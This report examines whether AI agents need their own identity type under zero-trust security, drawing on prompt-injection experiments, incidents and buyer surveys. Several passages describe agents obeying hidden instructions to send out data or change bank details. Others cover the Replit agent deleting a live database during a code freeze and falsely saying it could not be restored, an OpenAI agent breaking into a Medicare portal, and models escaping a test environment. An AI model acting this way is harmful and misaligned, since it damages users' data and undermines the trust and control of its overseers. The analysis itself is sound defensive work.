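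Identity controls can also miss dangerous combinations of permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulates a model that an attacker fully controls and reports that 18 attacks succeeded despite the limits. Four used a pair of permissions that the policy's author had not thought to forbid.

### Genuine agents passing on an attacker's words

Protecting each agent separately does not necessarily protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The researchers asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack, but they had hidden an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

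The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated everything in that request as an instruction from its user, so it sent the Slack message to Julie and then emailed the data to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, after which no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

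Alhindi found a similar weakness in a team of five accounting agents. Only one could read suppliers' emails, and it could not change anything at the bank. In 23 of 40 runs, a malicious note from an email still reached the coordinating agent, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed a supplier's bank details. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted the invoice number, order number, supplier and total. In 40 further runs, the note never reached an agent.

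These results show the limits of better delegation records. A signed chain can prove that a user authorised the coordinator and that the coordinator called the messaging agent, but the words of the request may still have come from an attacker. Giving all three agents a distinct identity type would not have separated the instruction from the data.

### The identity comparison that is missing

All these experiments change what an agent may do or which text can influence it, but none tests whether the agent's type of identity matters. In both of Alhindi's seL4 setups, the kernel identified the agent by a number that the agent could not alter. The fall from 48% to 7% therefore supports least privilege but does not show whether agents need their own identity type.

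No published test appears to run the same agent under a user's token, a service account and an agent-specific identity. The closest is *Delegation Without Trust* by Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), who work for the security vendor VotalAI. They compared two credentials for a compromised sub-agent in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions in the environment with a broad token copied from its parent agent, but an average of 1.5 with a short-lived token tied to its own workload identity and limited to its task.

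The difference in reach comes from the narrower permissions. A service account with access to the same one or two actions would have the same reach. Separately, tying the token to the workload identity protects against theft.

Kodathala isolated one kind of identity check, but it verified the person giving the instruction rather than the agent. The test used nine cases from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which researchers tried to misuse live agents. In one of the study's attacks, someone copied the name of an agent's owner. The agent detected the impostor in the usual channel, where it could compare account numbers. In a new channel, it accepted the impostor, who persuaded it to delete files and reassign administrator access.

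On their own, rules about actions and values stopped four of the nine cases. Adding a cryptographic signature to each user's messages stopped all nine, because the gateway could then let the owner use a tool and refuse everyone else. The signatures did not help in the bank test, because the hidden instruction and the real request reached the gateway under the same user's identity. Kodathala says any system with the same list of payees would have blocked the same calls.

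A direct test of identity types would have to hold the agent's permissions constant. Attacks would then probably succeed about as often under all three identities, since the bank would allow the same payments. Differences are more likely in how people manage the agent, which AgentDojo does not measure. Researchers could ask administrators to set up the same agent under each arrangement, then measure how much unnecessary access they granted and how long an investigator took to identify and stop the agent.

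### Tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift

Real incidents involve administrators, old credentials and configuration mistakes that benchmarks leave out. One of the largest incidents involved Drift, a chatbot that the software company Salesloft provides for corporate websites. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, which store sales and customer records, and in some cases to Google Workspace.

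Attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. According to CyberInsider, the tokens were valid, and the attackers searched the copied records for passwords and access keys to other systems. Google found that they had not exploited any flaw in Salesforce (Krebs on Security, 2025). A Google analyst said that more than 700 organisations might be affected (Enterprise Security Tech, *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*).

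The attackers ran their own Python program, so they did not need to manipulate the chatbot. They had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. If they took the tokens then, the tokens remained usable for at least five weeks.

Ordinary zero-trust rules would probably have prevented much of the damage. Tying each token to a key would have helped, unless the attackers had also taken the keys from Salesloft's systems. Narrower permissions would have reduced what each token could export, and checking behaviour during the session might have caught an unfamiliar program copying records in bulk. NIST lists both long-lived credentials and broad access as old failures. The same theft could have happened to any application connected to Salesforce, with or without a language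 model.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted the live database of a customer named Lemkin during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the database belonged to a demonstration app and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

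The agent used access that the platform had given it to work on Lemkin's project, not a stolen credential. The missing control was a boundary between test data and live data, since Replit used one database for previews, testing and production at the time. The code freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and the database did not enforce it.

Granting access to each resource separately is a basic zero-trust rule that would have stopped the deletion. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate development and production databases, better recovery and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change live code.

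According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, though the customer can still edit it by hand. The agent and its user therefore have different rights within the same project. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because when the customer publishes the app, Replit applies to the production database any structural changes the agent made to the development one. These can include deleted tables, so a customer who publishes without checking could lose live data.

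### The Australian Medicare portal

The third incident involved an agent from outside the affected organisation. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September and said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

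It is unclear whether the agent used a credential. If the portal served non-public files to anyone who requested them in the right way, it was not checking each request as zero trust requires. If the agent exploited a software flaw that bypassed the check, a correct access policy might not have helped. OpenAI could also have restricted which websites the agent could contact or what it could do there, but such restrictions can fail too. Alhindi describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the program that controlled their only connection to the outside.

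A distinct identity type in OpenAI's own directory would not have helped, because the portal had no reason to recognise it.

### Familiar failures and harmful uses of valid access

Alhindi describes a fourth case, an attack on agents connected to the software-sharing site GitHub. An agent reading public bug reports found one with instructions to copy data from private projects into a public project. Its token gave it access to all the projects, so it could comply.

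| Case | Whose access | Valid? | Missing control | Would ordinary zero-trust rules have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Customers' grants to Drift, used by thieves | Yes | Tokens tied to a key; narrower permissions | Probably much of it |
| Replit | The agent's access to the customer's project | Yes | Separate live database | Yes |
| GitHub | A token covering public and private projects | Yes | Separate access to private projects | Yes |
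| Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | A check on the non-public files, or limits on the agent | Unclear |

The Drift theft was a failure of familiar identity practice, because the person presenting the credential had no right to it. In the Replit and GitHub cases, the agent was entitled to its access but used it harmfully. Too little has been published about the Medicare case to place it in either group.

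This division matters to the dispute because the two camps propose remedies for different problems. Familiar failures support the ordinary-identity camp, since companies already know how to replace long-lived tokens and separate their databases, though many have yet to do so for agents. Dantuluri and Sundi examined four widely used ways of building agents and found that three, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, had no built-in limits on what a hijacked agent could do with its tools, so developers had to add their own.

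Harmful uses of valid access are better evidence for the distinct-type camp, because checking the agent's credential would not have revealed the problem. But the Replit and GitHub agents both had more access than they needed, and ordinary least privilege would have been enough to prevent the harm. Neither case shows an agent causing harm with only the permissions its task required. The tests and OpenAI's invoice example show this clearly. In the tests, an agent that is allowed to pay a bill uses that permission to pay an attacker.

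Replit's remedy somewhat supports treating agents as a distinct identity type, since the new restriction applies to the agent and not to the customer. But a company could put the same restriction on an ordinary software account, as it could with Microsoft's bans on powerful permissions.

Kodathala sorted the 11 cases in *Agents of Chaos*. Seven were failures of identity or authorisation, two were agents using up computing resources, and two fell outside access control. In one of those last two, an owner told an agent to do something destructive that the owner was entitled to do. The researchers who ran the tests were looking for weaknesses, so these proportions do not show how often each kind of failure happens in ordinary use.

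### Which incidents become public

Published incidents probably also underrepresent harmful uses of valid access. A credential theft is relatively likely to become public when it affects hundreds of customers and attracts outside investigators, as the Drift theft did. An agent that misuses its own access may leave only normal-looking entries in one company's log. The company may not notice the misuse, and if it does, it may not have to tell anyone.

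However, incidents involving AI agents are more likely to be reported because they are newsworthy. The loss of a demonstration database received international coverage because an AI agent had deleted it and the customer discussed it publicly. The same mistake by a contractor would probably have gone unreported.

Details of even well-known cases emerge slowly and in pieces. In its first notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security. The Medicare breach took about three months to become public, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays. By then, Hollingworth (2026) was reporting in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might be affected.

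Security vendors also write many of the detailed accounts, and they have a reason to choose incidents that their products address. For example, Foulger (2026) wrote *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* for Darktrace, which sells threat detection. Nobody publishes a count of the agents that worked with equally broad access and caused no harm, so these cases cannot show how likely such failures are.

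## What surveys and public comments say about buyers

Since 2025, several surveys have covered how companies identify their AI agents and which policies apply to those agents. Unlike incident reports, surveys include agents that cause no trouble. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry association, ran many of these surveys, usually with funding from a company that sells identity or security products. NIST's public consultation in early 2026 also collected opinions, from people who chose to write in.

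### How companies identify their agents

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. In January 2026 the CSA asked 228 IT and security professionals how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts. Aembit, a workload-identity vendor, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. An application or workload identity was the most common answer, at 52%, followed by a shared service account (43%), an identity dedicated to the agent (36%) and a person's identity (31%). Another 12% didn't know. The answers add up to 174%, which means many companies use several methods at once.

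Baron's conclusion that most agents "borrow" an identity goes further than the data. The percentages count companies, not agents, so a company with 500 agents on workload identities and one on a shared account would appear under both. The categories also overlap. An agent set up as the IETF draft recommends has a workload identity that belongs to it alone, so a respondent could reasonably tick either box or both. Baron's summary also reports that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell agents' actions from people's, but that figure includes anyone who gave a more modest answer than "very clearly", which 32% chose.

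Two other surveys covered how agents prove their identity. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran one for Strata Identity, which published the breakdown. The other is in *The Agentic IAM Pulse Report* (2026) from JumpCloud, which sells software for managing accounts, devices, and now agents.

| | Baron | Strata | JumpCloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Aembit | Strata Identity | JumpCloud |
| Respondents | 228 IT and security professionals | 285 | 261 decision-makers at US and UK organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees |
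| Dates | January 2026 | September and October 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 |
| Subject of the question | How an agent's identity is represented | How agents authenticate | How agents authenticate |
| Workload identity | 52% | No figure | 53% |
| Shared service account | 43% | 35% | 37% |
| Long-lived or static API key | No figure | 44% | 49% |
| Username and password | No figure | 43% | No figure |
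| A person's identity | 31% | No figure | No figure |
| The agent's own identity | 36% | No figure | No figure |

The figures are fairly consistent where they overlap. About half of companies give at least some agents a workload identity, and nearly as many give some agents a fixed key. A third or more use shared accounts. The older practices that NIST's post criticises are therefore common, including at companies that also use the recommended methods.

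Experience with agents doesn't seem to stop companies from using long-lived API keys. JumpCloud found that 71% of companies running agents in business-critical work, such as payroll or financial reporting, used them. These companies also used more methods on average (2.7, compared with 2.2 overall), so they were more likely to report any given method.

A separate identity also doesn't guarantee separate permissions. Asked what typically determines an agent's access, only 18% of Baron's respondents picked the agent's own permissions, while 25% picked predefined rules or automation logic and 23% picked the permissions of the person making the request. Using the person's permissions can be sound if the agent also has its own limits, as in the refund example, but the survey doesn't distinguish that arrangement from an agent that inherits everything the person can do.

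### How many have a policy

Estimates of how many companies have a policy for agents range from about a fifth to almost two-thirds, depending on what counts as a policy. The highest figure comes from Baron's survey, in which 64% of respondents agreed that their policies explicitly differentiate between agents and human users, though more than half of those agreed only "somewhat". In the same survey, 22% of respondents said their company applied its access rules to agents very consistently.

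JumpCloud asked respondents whether their agents were integrated into formal policies for identity and access management (IAM), the systems and rules that decide who may use what. Thirty-seven per cent said fully and 42% said partially. Another 17% managed agents outside formal systems, and 4% had no formal policies.

The figures are lower for specific procedures. In another survey, on non-human identities and AI, the Cloud Security Alliance found that fewer than a quarter of organisations had documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. SecurityBrief reports that 78% had no such policies. In the Strata-sponsored survey described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents and 32% kept one that was not updated in real time.

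A company can't apply a policy to an agent it doesn't know about. In a survey of 418 people sponsored by Token Security in January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems. Someone who reports full coverage may therefore be counting only the agents the company has approved.

JumpCloud's newer survey suggests that coverage has increased, but also that companies use the term "full integration" loosely. *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who's Governing Them?* (July 2026) surveyed 800 IT leaders in the United States and Britain. The share of organisations claiming full integration had risen from 37% to 45%, but only 21% had adopted governance controls for non-human identities, such as access reviews and named owners. If both percentages refer to the same companies, at least half of those claiming full integration lacked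 these controls.

The increase is uncertain. JumpCloud warns that the two surveys differed in wording, answer options and mix of respondents, and calls the trends "directional". The July survey also included only organisations that use Google Workspace as their main office software.

### Why CIOs and IT managers disagree

In JumpCloud's earlier survey, 68% of chief information officers (CIOs) said that their agents were fully integrated into formal IAM policies, compared with only 35% of IT managers and team leads.

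JumpCloud doesn't say how many people were in each group, but the number of CIOs can be estimated from the overall result. Across all 261 respondents the figure was 37%, two points above the managers' figure. If everyone except the CIOs answered as the managers did, CIOs made up about 6% of the sample, or roughly 16 people. A percentage from a group that small has a margin of error of more than 20 points. The group could have been larger if people with other job titles were less positive than the managers. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 33-point gap between CIOs and managers, but the true gap could be much narrower or wider.

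The two groups may also work for different companies. JumpCloud later wrote in *The Silent Rollback* that the managers were "on the same teams" as the CIOs, but the original report doesn't say this and describes a survey of individuals rather than matched pairs. If the CIOs in the sample worked for companies with better controls, both groups could be right.

CIOs and managers may also mean different things by "full integration". A CIO who has signed a policy covering all software may count agents as fully integrated from that day, while a manager may wait until every agent has an owner, a short-lived credential and an entry in the inventory. The manager is also more likely to have come across an agent that a colleague set up without asking. The gap between 45% and 21% in the July survey fits this explanation, since many respondents evidently didn't take "full integration" to include governance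 of non-human identities.

Over-optimism among executives may also explain JumpCloud's gap. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) reports a similar split on whether organisations continuously enforce least privilege. Among senior executives, 54% believed their organisation was completely effective at this, while 61% of practitioners disagreed. That question was not specifically about agents. If executives are generally more confident than their staff about access controls, the gap may have little to do with AI.

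JumpCloud suggests that CIOs are correctly applying the rules for service accounts, while managers can see that those rules don't cover agents (Sanjana Y, 2026, *How to Fix 3 Proven Zero Trust Flaws in AI Security*). If so, the gap between the two groups would reflect the dispute over identity types within ordinary companies. JumpCloud prefers this explanation, but it is a guess, because the company publishes no answers about which rules either group had in mind.

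Sanjana Y's remedy also complicates the argument, because it is close to the version of the ordinary-identity case that treats agents like employees. Sanjana Y rejects service-account rules for agents but does not call for a second set of policies. Each agent would have a record, a human owner and the same lifecycle as an employee, all under the policy engine that JumpCloud sells.

JumpCloud argues in *The Silent Rollback* that the managers' 35% is closer to the truth because most zero-trust frameworks were not built to govern agents, but this assumes the point in dispute. Its survey provides better evidence. It found that 59% of organisations had no central view of what their agents were doing, and 55% had no central way to shut them down. Those results would be hard to reconcile with full coverage at two-thirds of companies. Comparing CIOs' and managers' answers to these more concrete questions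 would help settle the matter, but JumpCloud reports only the combined figures.

### Counting 82 or 109 machine identities per person

Vendors often cite the number of machine identities per human identity to show the scale of the problem. *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025), an announcement by the identity-security vendor CyberArk, puts the number at 82. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,600 cybersecurity decision-makers in 20 countries, at organisations with at least 500 employees. The announcement doesn't define a machine identity.

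The figure of 109 comes from the next edition of the same report, which Palo Alto Networks published in 2026 after a survey of 2,930 decision-makers. This edition lists what it counts: service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens, workload identities and AI agents. Several of these are credentials, not principals, just as an employee's badge and password are not extra employees. A single refund agent with a workload identity, a certificate and an access token could therefore add three to the total.

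Palo Alto Networks attributes 79 of the 109 to AI agents, which leaves 30 for other machine identities. This makes the two editions difficult to compare. If agents were a small part of the 82 in 2025, other machine identities must have fallen by more than half in a year. Yet respondents named AI and machine identities as the joint leading causes of growth in identities, and expected machine identities to increase by another 77% in the next 12 months. A change in what people counted, or in how they estimated it, is more likely than a real fall.

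The figure of 79 agents per person is also hard to reconcile with JumpCloud's results. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees would have 79,000 agent identities. JumpCloud's respondents, at organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees, reported an average of 15.8 agents working with internal systems. Palo Alto Networks surveyed a different group of companies, but company size can't explain such a large difference. Its respondents may have counted each running copy of an agent, or each assistant built into office software. The company's examples include agents that only summarise meetings. It also reports that 99% of organisations use agents, whereas 18% of organisations in Baron's survey used none.

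Other surveys disagree on whether most companies have more machine identities than human ones. Digital IT News' *ConductorOne Future of Identity Report Released* puts the share of organisations with more non-human than human identities at 47%. JumpCloud found 53% in its first survey and 83% in its second. The average could still be 109 if a few companies had enormous numbers, but it would then be a poor guide to a typical buyer.

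Even an accurate ratio would not show whether agents need their own identity type. A large number of credentials is a reason to automate issuing and withdrawing them, but ordinary workloads already needed that automation when the ratio was lower.

### What NIST asked

Booth and colleagues published NIST's concept paper on 5 February 2026 and accepted comments until 2 April. They asked open-ended questions about possible uses, identification, authentication, authorisation, audit records and prompt injection.

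The authorisation questions come closest to the dispute. Besides asking how zero-trust principles can apply to agents and how to set least privilege when an agent's actions are unpredictable, Booth and colleagues ask:

- whether access policies can change while an agent is working;
- how an agent can prove that it has authority for a specific action;
- how an agent might convey the intent behind an action;
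- how to tie an agent's identity to that of a person who has to approve something.

One possible answer that Booth and colleagues suggest is Next Generation Access Control, a standard that represents users, resources and their attributes as a connected graph. An event, such as an agent opening a confidential file, can automatically change which connections in the graph grant access. This could reduce an agent's permissions partway through a job, although someone must still decide in advance which events matter. Booth and colleagues also propose tracking where prompts and data came from and using that information in access decisions. The check on procurement orders that Darapaneni and colleagues designed depends on the same information.

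The paper's stated aim is to apply existing identity standards and best practices to agents, which favours adaptation over a new identity type. It asks how those standards "might need to be adapted", how agents differ from other software agents, and what metadata an agent's identity needs. A respondent could argue for a new type in answer to either of the last two questions, but the paper never asks outright whether agents should have one. It concentrates on agents that a company controls, which workload identity fits best, and sets aside agents from untrusted outside sources, such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

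### How people responded

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a conference session about them, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". NIST has posted a summary of the comments to the project's resource hub and now accepts feedback at any time.

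NIST also drew on the comments, along with other conversations with industry, for its August post. The post describes companies and identity vendors as "aligned" on giving each agent its own record, which both sides of the identity-type debate already accept. Opinion is less settled on where agents should run, since many people expect cloud services to offer better protection but developers like running agents on their own machines. The post gives no count of respondents for either view.

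Commenters' positions could differ widely. In Khoury and Cerda's *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, the voice-security company Pindrop strongly supports applying existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE. SpruceID builds digital wallets and software for verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a holder can show to different organisations. In its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), the company describes agents as a new class of digital actor and wants NIST to compare OAuth delegation with an approach in which the agent carries a signed credential stating what it may do.

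That difference is smaller than the companies' wording makes it seem. Both want agents to have a verifiable identity and limited authority, and SpruceID's alternative also uses technology that predates agents. Each company recommends an approach that it has experience with or sells products for.

*Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asks NIST to add a behavioural safety credential to an agent's identity data, which a company should check before deploying the agent. It argues that an agent can log in correctly, stay within its authority and keep a perfect audit trail, yet still cause catastrophic harm through its behaviour. The credential would make agents a distinct identity type, because ordinary software has no such requirement. Its value would depend on the quality of the safety test, however, and an agent that passed could still encounter a malicious instruction that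 the testers hadn't tried.

NIST can use the 600 responses to identify problems to examine, but not to estimate how common each opinion is among buyers. One response may come from a trade association that represents hundreds of companies, and another from a start-up with no customers. Companies promoting a product or a standard also have more reason to respond than a hospital that only wants its scheduling agent to work.

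### Whether buyers want a new identity type

None of these surveys reports what buyers think about the disputed question of whether agents need an identity type with rules that don't apply to other software. The closest evidence is from Baron's respondents, who chose the capabilities that would most help them use more agents safely. Real-time visibility into what agents do came first, at 52%, and "clear identity separation" between agents and humans came second, at 45%. Choosing separation doesn't show that they want a distinct identity type, because a company could separate agents from people by giving each agent an ordinary service account. Short-lived permissions for a single task came lower, at 32%, even though both camps recommend them.

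When the Cloud Security Alliance asked people in its survey on non-human identities what they would count as an AI identity, they usually chose chatbots, service accounts, and keys or tokens. This suggests that buyers tend to place agents in categories they already use. However, the list mixes products, accounts and credentials, so someone who selected all three has said little about what an agent's record should contain.

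Survey respondents may not be the people who manage agents' identity records. Only 9% of Baron's respondents said identity teams had primary responsibility for how agents gain access, and 33% didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed. A respondent from a software team might call a shared key an identity, while an identity specialist would call it a credential.

Survey sponsors sometimes offer an opinion that their respondents didn't give. Token Security's chief executive calls agents a new type of identity in the announcement of the survey that found unknown agents at 82% of organisations. The respondents had reported agents that their companies couldn't find, a problem that an inventory of ordinary accounts might also have fixed.

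## How mature security programmes bring in a new identity type

Surveys have not settled whether agents need their own identity type, but organisations have faced similar decisions before. Employees' own phones, cloud servers and software robots all came into use at work before security teams had agreed on how to identify them.

### What "mature" means

The *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) is the US government's guide to progress in zero trust. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it for civilian federal agencies but recommends that other organisations consider it too. The model covers five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Each pillar has four stages. In the identity pillar, the stages differ mainly in how much an organisation has automated and how long access lasts.

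| Stage | Creating and removing identities | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | By hand | Permanent, with periodic review |
| Initial | Automated for ordinary users and the organisation's own software; by hand for privileged and external identities | Expires, with automated review |
| Advanced | Automated for everything except privileged users | Based on need and session, and tailored to actions and resources |
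| Optimal | Automated for all identities | Just in time, and just enough for each action |

In these terms, a mature programme has reached at least the Advanced stage. An administrator at the Traditional stage gives an agent lasting access and may not check that access again until the next review. At the Optimal stage, the agent automatically gets access to one resource for one action.

CISA's definition of an identity includes "non-person entities", so agents belong in the identity pillar. But the program around the language model is a workload, which belongs in the applications and workloads pillar, and CISA lists AI models in managed cloud services among the virtual assets in the devices pillar. If a different team runs each pillar, a company could end up with three partial records of the same agent.

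### Employees' phones and cloud servers

CISA puts an employee's own phone in the same category as a company laptop, but the rules differ because the organisation can see and control less of the phone. CISA says agencies should secure their own devices, manage the risks of outside devices they have authorised, and block all others from their resources.

An agent rented from a supplier resembles an employee's own phone, because the company can recognise it but can't inspect everything inside it. This precedent suggests giving the agent less access instead of creating a separate identity type for it. The comparison is limited because a rented agent may work all night, while a phone mostly sits idle until its owner uses it.

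Cloud servers made it harder for organisations to track their assets, because a technician can't stick a label on a virtual server that exists for ten minutes. In CISA's model, agencies progress from physical labels to digital identifiers and then to an automated inventory. At the Optimal stage, they also look for unusual patterns in how virtual assets appear and disappear. The same approach would suit sub-agents. The platform that starts them can record each one and raise an alert if an agent that normally starts three starts 300.

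Security programmes put phones under an existing identity type but created a new one, the workload identity, for cloud software. Neither case settles whether agents should get their own type. CISA's model describes targets, so it doesn't show how well agencies have met them.

### Software robots in the US government

Software robots are a closer precedent because they do office work through systems designed for people. Deloitte's *Strategies for digital labor identity management* describes them as applications that automate rule-based tasks by mimicking a user. A robot that copies figures into a payroll system may use the same screens as a clerk, so the organisation has to decide whether to give it the same kind of account.

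In May 2019, the White House's Office of Management and Budget sent US agencies memo M-19-17, *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (Vought, 2019). The memo includes automated technologies among the subjects that can have an identity, alongside people and devices. It requires agencies to keep the identities of robots and AI "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed", and to be able to issue, update, revoke and destroy a robot's credentials. It does not specify what kind of record a robot should have.

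Agencies struggled to apply the rule. Ken Myers of the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, told Federal News Network that many were using identity processes designed for humans. GSA published its *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* in January 2021 and last revised it in April 2025. A "digital worker" is a tool, application or agent that does a business task much as a person would and uses AI or other autonomous decision-making.

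GSA found problems with both kinds of existing record. Records for people required details that made no sense for a robot, such as its workstation location, and had no field for the person looking after it. Some agencies ran robots on service or group accounts instead, which made the robots harder to distinguish from other software.

GSA's solution is a modified user record. In its example of a hospital tool that suggests diagnoses, the tool has the first name "Diagnosis", the last name "DW01" and a new field, "Digital Worker", set to "True". The record also names two people:

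- The sponsor, a federal employee, is accountable for the tool's compliance and decides who has access to it.
- The custodian, who may be a contractor, runs it from day to day, changes its credentials and monitors its inputs and outputs.

Both must periodically confirm that they are still responsible. The record counts as a distinct identity type because it has its own fields, lifecycle and rules, even though the technical change is little more than a tick-box and some extra fields in the staff directory.

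Not every digital worker needs a record of its own. GSA scores each one on six factors, and an agency may decide that those with low scores don't need a unique identity. Two of GSA's examples show how the scoring works:

| Factor | Hospital diagnosis tool | Tool that maps Covid-19 data |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Unattended: 10 | Unattended: 10 |
| Most sensitive data | Health records: 55 | Public data: 0 |
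| Network access | Internal only: 5 | Internal and external: 10 |
| Effect of its output | Health or safety: 90 | Routine internal work: 5 |
| Account privileges | Standard: 10 | Standard: 10 |
| Acts on its own conclusions | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| Total and level | 170, Critical | 35, Low |

The mapping tool's score of 35 is the highest that still counts as Low. If GSA had treated the map as public reporting, the tool's output would have scored 25 instead of 5, raising the total to 55 and making the tool Moderate. A Moderate tool needs a sponsor, a custodian and an annual confirmation from each.

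### Which lessons carry over to agents

Naming a sponsor and a custodian carries over well to AI agents, as does GSA's requirement that people be able to stop a digital worker immediately and do its work by hand while it is suspended. When the playbook came out, Federal News Network described a three-step process. The current version has a fourth step, on maintaining and removing identities. The first versions of the IETF draft also neglected retirement, which suggests that people easily forget it while concentrating on getting new software to work.

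The scoring needs more changes. None of the six factors covers whether an outsider can write the text a digital worker reads. The mapping tool reads public websites and has access to an internal network. That may be acceptable for a program that only extracts numbers, but not for an agent open to prompt injection. GSA also gives little weight to autonomy. Acting without human review adds only 10 points to a score that can reach 250.

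GSA expects its validation process, which includes code reviews, to confirm that a digital worker "will only act as programmed". A code review can't confirm that for an AI agent. Confirming who is responsible every six or twelve months also misses short-lived sub-agents.

The 2025 revision's credential rules are also inconsistent. They ban passwords for High and Critical digital workers, yet include a 90-day schedule for changing those workers' passwords. GSA says the playbook is not official policy, and it gives no figures on how many agencies follow it or whether it has prevented any incidents. The playbook is therefore good evidence of the problems agencies faced, but weaker evidence that GSA's solution works.

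### Seven decisions in order

These precedents suggest an order for bringing in agents, in which each decision provides what the next one needs:

1. Find the agents already running, because nobody can control an agent they don't know about.
2. Name an owner, who can say what the agent is for and whether the organisation still needs it.
3. Ask whether an existing identity type fits.
4. Choose a credential that suits the type and the systems the agent has to reach.
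5. Set permissions, and decide which actions need someone's approval.
6. Decide what to log, including approvals and refusals.
7. Plan how to suspend and retire the agent before it starts work.

The third decision is where the two camps differ. DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* offers a useful test. DataRobot, which sells software for running AI, says an agent's identity is simply a workload identity if three conditions hold:

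- Each agent corresponds to exactly one workload.
- An authoritative registry records which agents exist and what they are.
- The agent's identity survives restarts and pauses, so the agent that comes back is provably the same one.

If any of these fails, DataRobot recommends a separate layer of agent identity above the workload.

A fixed nightly reporting agent can meet all three, so an ordinary workload identity is enough for it. It starts in one container at 2 a.m., reads the day's sales, writes a summary and stops. The company's list of scheduled programs can serve as the registry, and the issuer can check the software each night and give it the same identifier.

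An online shop's support agent answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. For each case, it starts one sub-agent to search the order history and another to check the courier's website. The sub-agents run inside the main program and have no workloads of their own, so the first condition fails. The third condition is also a problem because a customer may take two days to reply, and by then another copy of the program has taken over. Both copies may have the same workload identifier, but that doesn't show that the second is continuing the first one's task.

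DataRobot's test helps decide what to record, but it doesn't measure risk. If the nightly agent started including customers' comments in its summary, it would still meet all three conditions, but a prompt injection in a comment could now reach it. Failing the test doesn't prove that agents need a distinct identity type either, since ordinary web applications also run in multiple copies at once. The shop could meet the first condition by running each sub-agent as a separate workload, though this would add delay and cost. DataRobot says the conditions fail for most real groups of agents, but gives no count.

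### Taking the support agent through every step

Suppose the shop's security team finds that the support agent uses a service account shared with two older scripts. The team follows OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs and adds the agent to an inventory, recording its owner, its purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The entry should also list the kinds of sub-agent the agent may start.

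Under GSA's division of roles, the head of customer service would be the sponsor and an engineer would be the custodian. But GSA says a custodian should have about as much access as the digital worker. The engineer could then read customers' records and issue refunds, which a custodian's job may not require. Giving the engineer access only to the agent's logs and settings would be safer.

GSA's scoring would give this agent 120 points and rate it Critical, the same level as the hospital tool. The agent works unattended (10), handles personal data (55), uses internal and external networks (10), serves the public (25), has a standard account (10) and acts without review (10). GSA suggests a chief information officer or equivalent as the sponsor at this level, which seems excessive for an agent that sends parcel updates and small refunds. GSA lets agencies adjust the levels, and the shop could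 instead use the scores to decide which of its agents to deal with first.

The support agent failed DataRobot's test, so its record needs more than a workload identifier. It should also include the agent's sponsor, its permitted sub-agents and whom it may act for. The shop could use an agent type if its identity platform has one, or give the agent its own service account with extra fields. Either way, the record should show that the agent reads text from outsiders, so the policy engine can apply stricter rules to its requests.

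The agent then gets a short-lived workload credential, and each sub-agent gets a narrower token for its part of the case. The courier's tracking service, however, accepts only a fixed key. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, explains that in the company's Cowork product, a proxy outside the agent's sandbox adds the real credentials to each request. The shop's agent could use the courier's key this way without holding it.

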